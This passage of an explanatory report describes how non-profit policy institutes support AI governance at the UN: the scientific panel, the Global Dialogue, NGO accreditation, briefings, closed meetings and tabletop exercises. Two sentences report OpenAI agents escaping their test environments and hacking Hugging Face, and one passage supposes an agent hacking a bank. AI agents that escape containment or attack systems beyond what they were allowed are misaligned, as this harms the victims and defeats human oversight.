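# How non-profit policy institutes support AI governance at the United Nations

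## How does the United Nations deal with AI, and where can non-governmental bodies take part?

Policy institutes, also called think tanks, are non-profit bodies, legally independent of government, that research public policy and advise policymakers. Several work on artificial intelligence (AI) at the United Nations (UN), where 193 member states negotiate about the technology. They brief diplomats, bring them together, comment on draft texts and sometimes propose new institutions. Most member states treat the risks of AI and access to its benefits as one subject, partly because so few of them have companies that build frontier AI, today's most capable general-purpose systems.

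AI is a recent topic at the United Nations. Five delegations raised it in the General Assembly's yearly debate of heads of state and government in 2022. In September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

### The bodies involved

The General Assembly is the UN body in which every member state has a seat and a vote. It acts by resolution. Unlike a treaty, which binds the states that consent to it, normally by signing and then ratifying it, a resolution is not ratified. On most matters the UN Charter gives the Assembly only the power to recommend, so a government can vote for a resolution and then ignore it without breaking international law. The Assembly can make decisions about the UN itself, such as creating a panel, fixing its members' terms, approving a budget or giving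 the UN's staff a task.

Resolution 79/325, which the UN General Assembly adopted in August 2025, created a scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI but did not oblige any government or company to change how it builds or uses the technology. Chatham House, a London policy institute, expected the two bodies to be "mostly powerless" in practice, but thought that norms agreed there could still have influence (*Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?*, 2025).

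The fifteen-member Security Council can make decisions that bind governments on matters of peace and security, but the United States, China and three other permanent members can each veto them. The Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI in September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, said at the meeting that talks between countries about AI must not turn into "global governance".

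The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff, carries out what member states decide, and can use the post to appeal publicly to governments. At a summit in Barbados in November, António Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He cannot adopt such a framework for them, but he can choose advisers and recommend experts for appointment, and he has done both on AI.

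The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which replaced the Secretary-General's technology envoy on 1 January 2025, handles the UN's daily work on AI. According to UN ODET's *Who we are*, the office's tasks include advising the UN's leadership, supporting negotiations between governments and talking to companies, academics and civil society. Its resources are modest. The Assembly asked for staff support for the two AI bodies "within existing resources" and invited states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, provided the UN makes them public. Chatham House reported that some experts were concerned that money from technology firms could compromise the bodies' independence.

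Countries negotiate through their permanent missions, the diplomatic offices they keep at the UN in New York and Geneva. The ambassador in charge of a mission is called the Permanent Representative. A mission has to follow the whole UN agenda, so in a small one the diplomat who covers AI usually covers many other subjects too.

### How a resolution comes about

When a text concerns the whole membership, the President of the General Assembly often appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, commonly one from a developed and one from a developing country. For resolution 79/325 they came from Spain and Costa Rica. Co-facilitators first consult delegations, and sometimes outsiders, and then write the first full text, called a zero draft. Delegations go through it paragraph by paragraph in readings, requesting additions and deletions. The co-facilitators consider these requests and issue a revision.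 The cycle repeats until they judge that further rounds would gain little. They then usually place the text under silence, which means they set a deadline for objections. If no delegation objects in time, the text stands, but a single objection can reopen the talks.

The text then goes to the full Assembly as a numbered draft. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, said it had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). Consensus means that no member asked for a vote, so a government may dislike a text and still let it through.

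In the second route, one government writes a draft, gathers co-sponsors and takes it to the General Assembly or one of its six main committees. That government can choose whose suggestions to consider, including those from outside government, whereas co-facilitators have a reason to consult widely because they need wording that nearly everyone can accept.

### From an advisory body to a Global Dialogue

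In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts serving in a personal capacity. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, most of them in the global South, belonged to none. The report recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue open to every member state, along with an exchange for technical standards and a network of training centres.

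The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each sponsored a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly in 2024, and both passed by consensus. The US-led resolution, adopted on 21 March, dealt with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The China-led resolution, adopted on 1 July, dealt with capacity-building, meaning the training, money, equipment or advice that enables a country to do something for itself. In September 2024 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation in which they promised a panel and a dialogue on AI but left the design for later.

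Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set out a more limited design than the advisers had proposed. It provides for one Global Dialogue on AI Governance a year, lasting at most two days, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) of 40 members with three-year terms. The Scientific Panel writes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". Military AI is outside the remit of both the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel. The advisers had wanted two dialogues a year, at which governments could also share serious AI incidents, and a panel that would issue extra reports when new risks emerged.

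The Panel may also publish thematic briefs, which have been broader in scope than the term suggests. One from September 2026 described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments that July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Choosing the Panel's members took until February 2026. Guterres recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, under rules that excluded UN employees and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. On 12 February, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states cast no recorded vote. The US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General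 Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing a possible conflict of interest.

The margin makes support for the Panel look somewhat stronger than it is. One of the two votes against came from the United States, which has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the Panel's first report.

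The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations (in UN usage, participants that are not governments) also attended. The Panel presented its report, but its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations. They argued that doing so would politicise the evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

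The meeting's main written product was a summary by the Co-Chairs. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
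- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would dispute any of this, so it reveals little about the harder questions. Governments did not negotiate the summary line by line, so none of them is committed to it. The Dialogue had no power to adopt rules for frontier AI, set up an inspectorate or spend money. The Assembly left even the drafting of "common understandings" to the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, which will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Member states may also decide during the review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

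The consensus of 2025 has since weakened. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI governance over objections from the United States and the European Union. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which drew on the UN's press release, reports a vote of 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions; Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and the full Assembly was due to take it up in December. According to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), the text concerns support for the Panel and the Dialogue, which the Assembly had created without a vote fifteen months earlier.

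### The formal ways in

Non-governmental bodies have no vote in these processes and no general right to attend readings of a draft. They can, however, have a recognised standing. The oldest kind is consultative status with the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a UN organ of 54 member states. Article 71 of the Charter allows ECOSOC to consult non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Member states set the current rules in ECOSOC's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), which provides for three grades of status. The numbers in the last column come from an ECOSOC list (2023).

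| Grade | Who qualifies | Written statements to ECOSOC | Holders, end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Large international NGOs active across most of ECOSOC's agenda | Up to 2,000 words; may also propose agenda items | 142 |
| Special | NGOs with special competence in a few of its fields | Up to 500 words (1,500 for its commissions) | 5,229 |
| Roster | NGOs that can contribute occasionally | By invitation, up to 500 words | 966 |

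Organizations with general or special consultative status may send observers to public meetings of ECOSOC and its subsidiary bodies. Those on the Roster may attend when the meeting concerns their field. A pass to enter UN buildings is probably worth more to a policy institute than the right to submit a 500-word statement. *Working with ECOSOC* (2018), a UN guide for applicants, lists "opportunities to network and lobby" among the benefits.

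Most policy institutes would apply for special status, but ECOSOC wrote the rules with membership organisations in mind. An applicant should have a representative structure, answer to members who control its policies, and draw most of its basic funds from those members or from national affiliates. An institute funded mainly by foundation grants must explain why to the satisfaction of ECOSOC's Committee on NGOs. It must also declare any government money and show that it has existed for at least two years.

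Nineteen member states sit on that Committee, which recommends applicants to ECOSOC for approval. At its resumed session in 2026, it granted status to 90 of 463 applicants, according to *UN NGO Committee resumed session* by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), which helps activists use the UN. It accepted 71 of the 102 new applicants, but only 19 of the 361 whose cases it had put off at earlier sessions. Any member can delay a decision by asking a question, and China, Pakistan and India asked more than half of the questions. In an extreme case described in CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee*, the International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited 15 years for status while India obstructed its application.

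ISHR and CIVICUS both campaign for a more open Committee, so readers may discount their wording, but the counts don't depend on it. It is less clear how much the problem affects AI policy institutes. The long delays that the two groups describe fall mainly on organisations that a particular government dislikes, often over human rights. An institute that writes about a Committee member's use of facial recognition may therefore be more likely to face delays than one that writes about testing AI models.

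A more important limit for AI is that consultative status applies to ECOSOC, while the Panel and the Dialogue belong to the General Assembly. The Charter makes no provision for NGOs in other areas of the UN's work, as SUNS (1996), a news service on trade and development, pointed out when ECOSOC adopted the rules. ECOSOC asked the Assembly at the time to examine the gap. Thirty years later, the Assembly still decides how NGOs can take part separately for each process.

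An NGO without consultative status can apply for accreditation to a single UN conference. It sends the organisers evidence of its competence, its finances and the make-up of its governing body. Member states have 14 days to comment, and the committee preparing the conference decides. NGOs that already have status are usually admitted. Under the 1996 rules, taking part "does not entail a negotiating role" for either group.

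The Global Dialogue was open to non-governmental bodies because the General Assembly had defined it as a meeting of governments and "all relevant stakeholders". Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported that the Co-Chairs also invited stakeholders to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions. But five civil society coalitions wrote afterwards that chances for direct engagement with governments "remained limited". In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they asked for help with visas, especially for participants from the global South, and for two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

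Written consultation is cheaper than attending in person and needs no visa. The organisers received more than 1,500 submissions in the six months before Geneva. The form completed by CCG and GNI (2026), an Indian university centre and an international partner, allowed 300 words to explain a choice of priorities. A single submission can hardly change a government's position, but together the submissions gave the Co-Chairs a useful picture of where groups disagreed. Tanner and colleagues noted that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first.

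The remaining way to take part is as an individual. Members of the Advisory Body served in a personal capacity, and so do members of the Scientific Panel. A researcher at a policy institute can therefore hold a seat, but the institute cannot, and the researcher has no mandate to speak for it. Panel members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests for as long as they serve. The Panel may also consult outside experts informally.

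### Which bodies are policy institutes?

The 1996 rules list two reasons for consulting NGOs: to obtain expert advice from organisations with special competence, and to let organisations that represent "important elements of public opinion" express their views. Policy institutes base their claim to be heard on the first reason, and campaign groups chiefly on the second. CIVICUS, for example, researches the NGO Committee carefully, but it uses that research to support a demand and ends its article with calls for action. The difference is one of emphasis, since institutes also have preferences and campaigners often know their subject better than anyone else present.

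Companies have expertise that no institute can match, but they answer to their owners. They cannot hold consultative status, although trade associations can. Universities exist to teach and do research, and their staff usually advise governments as individuals. The UN also has its own research bodies, such as the United Nations University, whose work can look just like a policy institute's. But they are part of the organisation they advise, and UN guidance on consultative status excludes bodies established by governments or intergovernmental agreements.

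Some organisations are hard to classify. The Center on International Cooperation is part of New York University but does the work of a policy institute. In January 2026 it published *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), which advises on the agenda and format of the first Dialogue. The United Nations Foundation is a charity separate from the UN, but its purpose is to support the UN. In February 2026 it brought ambassadors, UN officials, companies and civil society groups to its New York office to discuss the Panel and the Dialogue. Its *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarises the meeting. The Brookings Institution in Washington, which published the account by Tanner and colleagues, is a policy institute by any legal test, but a notice in that article lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its donors. According to the notice, the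 donations are unrestricted and did not influence the findings.

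## Why do governments want outside help, and what do institutes do for them?

At the Barbados summit in November 2026, António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. The figure appears in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of a UN news report. That is about two-thirds of the countries in Geneva, whether the total was 163 or the more than 170 given in EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), a page from the EU's diplomatic service. The claim can't be literally true, because all 193 member states had a seat when the General Assembly adopted its two AI resolutions in 2024. Guterres probably meant meetings devoted to AI. If so, his figure is close to the 118 countries that his Advisory Body had counted outside the main AI initiatives.

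### Small missions and a long agenda

A government can vote on AI without employing anyone who follows the subject. *Diplomacy in the AI Era* (Foloppe, 2025), a master's thesis from Geneva, defines a small mission in the city as one with five or fewer diplomats. The Central African Republic has four. Fiji and Mauritius have had the same number, with more than 20 UN agencies and other international organisations in the city to follow, according to Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative's *Commonwealth Small States at the UN Human Rights Council*. The 183 states present in Geneva employed 4,062 people in their missions in 2024, according to Global Challenges' *Diplomacy Today* (2025), or about 22 each, but that figure covers all employees, not only diplomats, and the biggest missions raise the average.

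The gap is at least as wide in New York, where the General Assembly negotiates. Some governments send hundreds of people to its sessions and others send a handful, according to *Who cares about the UN General Assembly?* (Vlcek, 2023). National wealth explains only part of this difference, since Nigeria and Bangladesh also send large delegations. The agenda grew from 120 items and sub-items in 1946 to 335 in 2016, and many meetings run at the same time.

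For *How Can a Country Project Its Soft Power in the United Nations?* (2024), a student project at Columbia University, Ahmed, Almutairi and colleagues interviewed diplomats at ten missions in New York. All of them raised the need to set priorities, and several used the phrase "pick your battles". Diplomats from six small missions in Geneva told Foloppe that they put national priorities first and usually choose general debates over technical meetings. For a country without an AI industry, a negotiation about AI will often be neither a national priority nor a general debate. Some of the Geneva diplomats added that other delegations forget to ask for their views, or ask only when they need support for or against a resolution.

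Diplomats can ask their capital for instructions, but officials there may be asleep and unable to respond in time. Morning negotiations in Geneva happen when it is night in Barbados, and afternoon ones when it is night in Nauru. Even a prompt answer may be of little use if the ministry has no AI specialist either. Instructions also go out of date quickly. For example, a position written in June 2026 could not have accounted for the escape of OpenAI's agents in July.

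When diplomats leave a post, what they learned there tends to go with them. Pérez-Hernández, who advised the co-facilitators of resolution 79/325, writes in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* that posts rotate every three to four years. A diplomat who arrived in New York in 2022, when hardly any delegation mentioned AI in the general debate, would probably have moved on by 2026, when most delegations mentioned it.

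Small missions have ways of coping without institutes. They divide up meetings, share notes and use AI. The diplomats Foloppe interviewed described using chatbots to summarise reports and draft speeches, and one admitted to sometimes entering sensitive information to save time. Pérez-Hernández thinks three diplomats with well-configured AI agents could cover ground that once required fifteen, though his evidence is a few months of his own simulations, which he calls early and imperfect. If he is even partly right, a mission no longer needs an institute to summarise public documents. It may still need one to find out what those documents leave out, such as which wording another delegation would privately accept.

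### Information in return for access

Governments mainly want information from institutes and help turning it into text, while institutes want contact with negotiators. The two sides rarely call this a trade, but the acknowledgements in their publications often show it.

In 2023 and 2024 the International Peace Institute, a policy institute in New York, worked with Singapore to run roundtables on small states. Singapore convenes the Forum of Small States, an informal group of 108 countries with populations near or below 10 million. Ambassadors from twelve countries co-hosted the roundtables, and Singapore's foreign minister wrote the foreword to the resulting study, *Small States and the Multilateral System* (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024). The partnership gave the institute time with a dozen ambassadors, which few institutes could get through invitations alone. In return, Singapore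 got a study it could share with the Forum's other members, with advice on how to build expertise in one subject and use it to chair negotiations.

The student project at Columbia worked in much the same way on a smaller scale. Portugal's mission wanted to know how other countries gain influence at the UN, and it helped the students approach sixteen missions, ten of which gave interviews. These missions would have had little reason to see the students without Portugal's help. In return, Portugal got candid remarks that its own diplomats might not have heard.

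Drafting help is harder to document, because governments publish the wording they adopt under their own names. Foloppe, drawing on earlier research, notes that small delegations sometimes add consultants or people from civil society to their teams, whom one scholar calls "mercenary negotiators". It is probably more common for an institute to email a suggested sentence to a diplomat, who decides what to do with it.

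Institutes are usually not in the room when delegations go through a draft, so they value access to diplomats who are. These diplomats can explain which sentence is contested and why. An institute that knows this can give better advice to the next mission, which then has more reason to talk to it. Institutes therefore also have a reason to avoid annoying the governments that give them access.

### Briefings and courses

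*ASEAN officials and diplomats deepen regional cooperation on AI diplomacy* (2026) describes a four-day online course that Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, gave in December 2025 to officials and diplomats from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The course began with the governance of civil and military AI, then covered disinformation and the use of AI in diplomats' daily work. Participants then worked in groups to pick out the most pressing AI risks for their own institutions, assess what existing governance instruments could do about them, and look for practical steps. Clingendael does not state the price or the funder, or report what participants did differently afterwards.

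DiploFoundation, which the governments of Malta and Switzerland set up in 2002 to help small and developing states, offers a wider range of help. Each month its staff update science and technology diplomats in Geneva on the latest negotiations and take questions. Before the Global Digital Compact, it gave diplomats in New York two rounds of training and held a two-day discussion in Geneva. It also designs courses at governments' request. These details come from Digital Watch's *DiploFoundation*, which is in effect a self-description because DiploFoundation runs Digital Watch. The Simon Institute in Geneva also teaches diplomats about AI.

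All six diplomats Foloppe asked wanted training in AI tools. One suggested a one-day course called "Become the best expert in your field thanks to AI".

Governments often pay little or nothing for an institute's help because a donor covers the bill. For example, the US mission in Geneva supported a DiploFoundation series in 2023 and 2024 that explained technologies such as AI and quantum computing to small missions. The greater burden is staff time. A four-person mission that sends one diplomat on a four-day course loses a quarter of its diplomatic staff for most of a week.

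Courses can fail because the trained person moves to another post. They can also cover too much. A four-day course that includes military AI, disinformation and office software leaves little time for the disputed paragraphs of any one text, so a two-hour briefing during a negotiation may be more useful. Newcomers also can't easily tell which topics the teacher has left out. DiploFoundation's courses have reached more than 7,500 people from 208 countries and territories, but that number doesn't measure whether those people negotiate better.

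### Closed meetings

Diplomats speak more freely when nobody will quote them by name. Many institutes therefore hold meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else attended.

The United Nations Foundation's meeting on 5 February 2026 shows what such an event can offer. The missions of Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted it, so the invitation had the backing of three governments. Participants discussed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue for two hours, a week before the Assembly voted on the Panel's members. The Foundation's published summary does not mention the Chatham House Rule but follows a similar practice. It links to the co-hosts' opening remarks under their names and attributes most of the rest to "participants" or to governments in general.

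The discussion gave diplomats practical information they could take back to their missions the same morning. More than 40 countries had taken part in early consultations on the Dialogue, and diplomats from other countries could now learn what those countries had asked for: clear timelines, online access for officials in capitals, and an agenda that did not make them choose between safety and innovation. Participants pointed out that governments still lacked shared definitions of harm and shared safety thresholds. The Dialogue's Co-Chairs said they wanted to avoid sessions made up only of speeches.

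Some organisers try to turn private conversations into public documents. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit that works on AI governance, held closed sessions in Athens in 2025 on serious AI incidents and on "red lines", meaning limits that AI developers or users must never cross. It transcribed the sessions, removed the names and analysed the transcripts for a report. Public documents can also inform private conversations. Tanner and colleagues published their account of the summer's AI summits as a background guide for a meeting under the Rule on 23 July 2026.

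AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, asked donors for $60,000 to hold a 55-minute session for ministers and senior officials at the AI summit in India in February 2026, followed by two or three private calls and a confidential memo. Of this, $30,000 was for staff, $27,500 for the activities and $2,500 for administration. The aim was to produce three or four proposals that governments would help to design, at least one of them backed by a senior decision-maker. AI Safety Asia (2026) later reported that the session had taken place. The organisation may have spent a different amount, but the request suggests that a short meeting with senior people and its follow-up cost about as much as a junior researcher for a year.

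Private meetings can also do harm. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) is mainly about unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese, where the stakes are higher than at a breakfast meeting in New York. It warns that officials may think participants are conducting foreign policy without authorisation, and that discussing powerful AI may leave people keener to build it than to make it safe. It recommends inviting people from third countries, keeping remarks confidential, and publishing a summary if participants agree.

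For small missions, the guest list may matter more. Foloppe argues that large delegations keep their advantage partly through informal, exclusive meetings. An institute that invites the diplomats it already knows will tend to reinforce that advantage, and even an open invitation does little for a mission with nobody free to attend. None of the three co-hosts in February was a small state.

### Simulation exercises

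In a tabletop exercise, officials receive an invented crisis in stages and decide what they would do. Chatham House co-hosted one about an AI incident alongside the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026. Four months earlier, Chatham House (2026) had called for diplomatic back-channels for AI emergencies, like the "red phones" of the Cold War. It also called for companies to share more with governments, since companies hold most of the data on AI's capabilities and failures.

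Luo and Miailhe (2026) describe a similar event in detail. On 24 August 2026 the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council, a regional network of business people, academics and officials, gathered about forty people from a dozen economies in Dalian, China, alongside a meeting of the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC. AI Safety Asia ran the exercise, in which two groups dealt with an AI-related disruption to shipping over three rounds. After each round, every participant separately recorded how worried they were, how much economic damage they expected and how well they understood the cause.

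Worry and expected damage rose sharply from the second round, while understanding stayed low until late in the exercise. The organisers concluded that an arrangement that starts only after someone confirms the cause will start too late. In the scenario, each AI system did what its operator intended, and the trouble came from how the systems interacted. Both groups asked for a cooperation channel that governments agree on in advance. The next day, the council submitted a paper with these results to an APEC policy dialogue. The council's executive director, Kaewkamol Pitakdumrongkit, who had co-written the study of small states with Lupel, briefed senior officials.

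The US research organisation RAND worked with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila to run three exercises for governments in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes how fifteen to twenty senior officials per session played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had backed the model, so acting against its developer meant admitting a mistake. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model for anyone to download, and the government lost whatever leverage it had over FlowGPT. The officials spent much of their time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, and said afterwards that they wanted thresholds agreed in advance.

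The design of a scenario strongly influences what people learn from it. Players who have no emergency channel will tend to want one, so exercises designed by advocates of crisis preparation are likely to end in calls for it. But officials struggled to recognise what kind of event they were dealing with in both the European and Asian scenarios, which were quite different. That makes it less likely that the script caused the problem.

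A small state might need a different exercise scenario. In November, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked what should happen if a company's AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She wanted the company to pay, and she wanted her government to require, as a condition of buying the company's models, a "kill switch" that would cut off access to them. An exercise could show whether her officials would know when to use the switch and which public services would stop working if they did.

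Exercises also have a limit for negotiators. ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026) announces a Geneva session, organised by Bath Spa University, that started from the complaint that officials can rehearse crisis decisions in tabletop exercises but have no equivalent method for testing an agreement. Officials may leave an exercise convinced that they need a hotline and still not know whether a given paragraph of an agreement would create one.

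### Agenda papers

A new UN process begins with a mandate and a date, and its chairs have to plan the rest. The President of the General Assembly appointed the Co-Chairs of the first Global Dialogue on 31 October 2025, which gave them about eight months to prepare. In January 2026, New York University's Center on International Cooperation offered them and the member states an agenda, funded by Norway.

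Camelli and de Mooij started from the premise that two days of prepared national statements would be a waste. They proposed that governments use the first two Dialogues to work towards a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a single framework with six annexes:

- a common method for testing frontier models
- a declaration on AI and the integrity of information
- a framework for access to computing power, data and skills
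- guidelines for governments' own use of AI
- a mechanism to make national rules compatible
- a paper on options for coordinating the various institutions

A list like this is clearly useful to a Co-Chair with little staff, even if they reject half of it. The Dialogue has to manage within the UN's existing resources, so someone had to do the preparatory thinking with other funds. An institute can write such a paper without a government commissioning it, and a sponsor such as Norway can support the work without presenting the proposals as its own. It is fair to ask of any such paper whether the sponsor's money affects the advice.

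This agenda's weakness is its size. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as a format in which governments do not negotiate, yet their Roadmap consists of six documents for governments to negotiate and carry out, any of which could occupy diplomats for a year. A long paper can also add to the workload it is meant to reduce. A diplomat who covers ten subjects may read only the summary and the table, in which case two pages and the offer of a phone call might have been more useful.

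### Continuity between chairs and hosts

Each Global Dialogue has its own Co-Chairs, and ambassadors change posts. The incoming team gets the published record but may not learn why its predecessors dropped an idea or which delegation they had promised to consult.

The Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab, a new programme at the University of Oxford, aims to fill this gap. According to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab*, it supports governments that lead diplomatic processes on AI and helps them keep "knowledge and momentum across cycles and handovers". It offers them private discussions, briefings written for the occasion, and contact with officials who do the same job elsewhere. The university's page does not list any government that has used the service, a price or any results, so for now it shows only what the Lab offers.

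The Lab's directors have made their case mostly by pointing to the AI summits outside the UN, which moved from Paris in 2025 to Delhi in 2026. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler et al., 2026) argues that the series suffers because each host sets its own agenda and improvises a secretariat. It argues for a more durable secretariat and for technical meetings that continue however large the public event becomes. The UN has less of this problem because its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies stays in place when the Co-Chairs change. But UN staff serve all member states and have to be careful about giving one ambassador frank advice about another, which leaves some room for an outsider to give that advice.

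Regular meetings can provide some of the same help. AI Safety Connect, a group that brings officials and researchers together, meets every six months, alternating between the AI summits and the General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. People who attend both can carry ideas from one to the other.

Pérez-Hernández would solve the problem with an AI agent that answers questions from the files. A diplomat's successor could ask it what the country's position on the last draft was. The agent would cost less than a university programme, and a government could keep control of it, provided it can secure the system. However, the agent could draw only on what somebody had written down, and diplomats often don't record why they made a concession.

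Relying on an institute to remember a process's history has risks. If the institute's staff understand the process better than its chairs do, the chairs may come to depend on them, and the institute may lose its funding while the chairs still need its help. New hosts are also entitled to change direction, and staff who are attached to the old plan might make that harder.

### National AI strategies

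A country's UN mission can only defend a position if its government has one. Ahmed and colleagues concluded from their interviews that visible support from the capital is vital to a mission's credibility. They also found that the small states other diplomats most admire are those whose work at the UN matches a priority at home, and their interviewees named Singapore on digital questions and Slovenia on bees. A national AI strategy can link a mission's work to priorities at home by stating what the country wants from AI and which ministry is in charge.

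Institutes help to write such documents and to build the offices that carry them out. The government usually has to request this help, since an outsider can't interview ministries or propose a budget without permission. Some of this work concerns diplomacy. Devex's *Why more lower-income nations are engaging in tech diplomacy* reports that the Tony Blair Institute, a non-profit founded by the former British prime minister, was working with the Senegalese government while it considered whether to appoint a digital ambassador. The institute was also planning a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum on how to train more technology diplomats from Africa. Appointing an ambassador is a much smaller step than writing a strategy, but it raises a similar question about what the government wants from technology companies and other states.

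Governments can also get this help from each other. In partnership with China, the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs has organised a workshop for officials from Africa and the Asia-Pacific on gaps in their national AI governance. It includes a five-day study tour and draws on China's experience with AI for small businesses, according to Digital Watch's *UN DESA launches AI governance workshop for Africa and Asia-Pacific officials*. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which could let countries choose their advisers more freely if member states pay into it.

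A strategy takes far more of officials' time than a briefing does, and a bad one can do more harm. Advisers who work from a template and leave before the ministries have negotiated over funding can produce a document that would suit any country. Advisers also tend to recommend what they know. A government that takes advice from Beijing, London and a local university will at least notice where they disagree.

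### An invented example: ten days to answer a draft

In this invented example, a small island state has three diplomats in New York, one of whom covers AI along with health, climate finance and the UN budget. The co-facilitators of a resolution on AI circulate a revised draft and ask for written comments within ten days. A new paragraph 14 calls on every state to report serious AI incidents to a UN contact point within 72 hours. Paragraph 22, which had promised money for capacity-building, now invites voluntary contributions instead.

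Without help, the diplomat reads the draft on Wednesday, between two budget meetings. She notices the change about money but overlooks the reporting duty because it sounds sensible. An AI assistant summarizes both paragraphs well, but she doesn't think to ask it who in her country would detect an incident. Her capital replies on the eighth day that the mission should support the Group of 77, and she sends no comments of her own.

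Now suppose she can draw on all six forms of help, only two of which take place during the ten days. On Tuesday an institute briefs her by phone for half an hour and points out that a 72-hour deadline is short for a state without a national cybersecurity team. On Thursday she learns at a closed breakfast that four other missions have the same worry and that one of the paragraph's main supporters would privately accept a longer deadline for small states.

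The rest of the help came earlier. She learned what an AI incident is in a course the previous year, so the phone call can begin with the draft. Her ministry took part in a simulation in the spring and discovered that it would probably hear about an incident from the company involved or from the newspapers. She therefore wants the resolution to call on developers to inform affected governments, and she shortens a sentence from an agenda paper that does this. A university programme that had worked with the previous co-facilitators can tell her that they deliberately left "serious" undefined because two large delegations could not agree on a definition, so she leaves it undefined too. The national AI strategy names an office in the capital responsible for such questions, and that office answers her on the sixth day.

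On the ninth day she sends the co-facilitators two amendments, supported by three other missions. One gives states without a cybersecurity team seven days to report, and the other calls on developers to notify governments. She knows that the institute that briefed her has campaigned for fast reporting, so before sending the text she asked an engineer at her country's telephone company whether seven days was realistic. She has found no way to restore the money in paragraph 22, because the countries that would have to pay don't want to. The co-facilitators may reject both amendments, and at the next reading she will have to defend them without the institute's staff beside her.

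## How can influence be recognised, and what does experience in climate and arms talks show?

If the co-facilitators in the invented example accept the seven-day deadline, the institute that briefed the diplomat could tell its donors that it had helped to change a UN resolution. But four other missions already had the same worry, and one of the paragraph's main supporters was privately ready to give way, so the change might have come without the phone call. The institute had also campaigned for fast reporting, so its advice may have produced a result it did not want. Even in an invented case, where all the facts are known, it is hard to say how much the institute mattered.

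### Why credit is hard to assign

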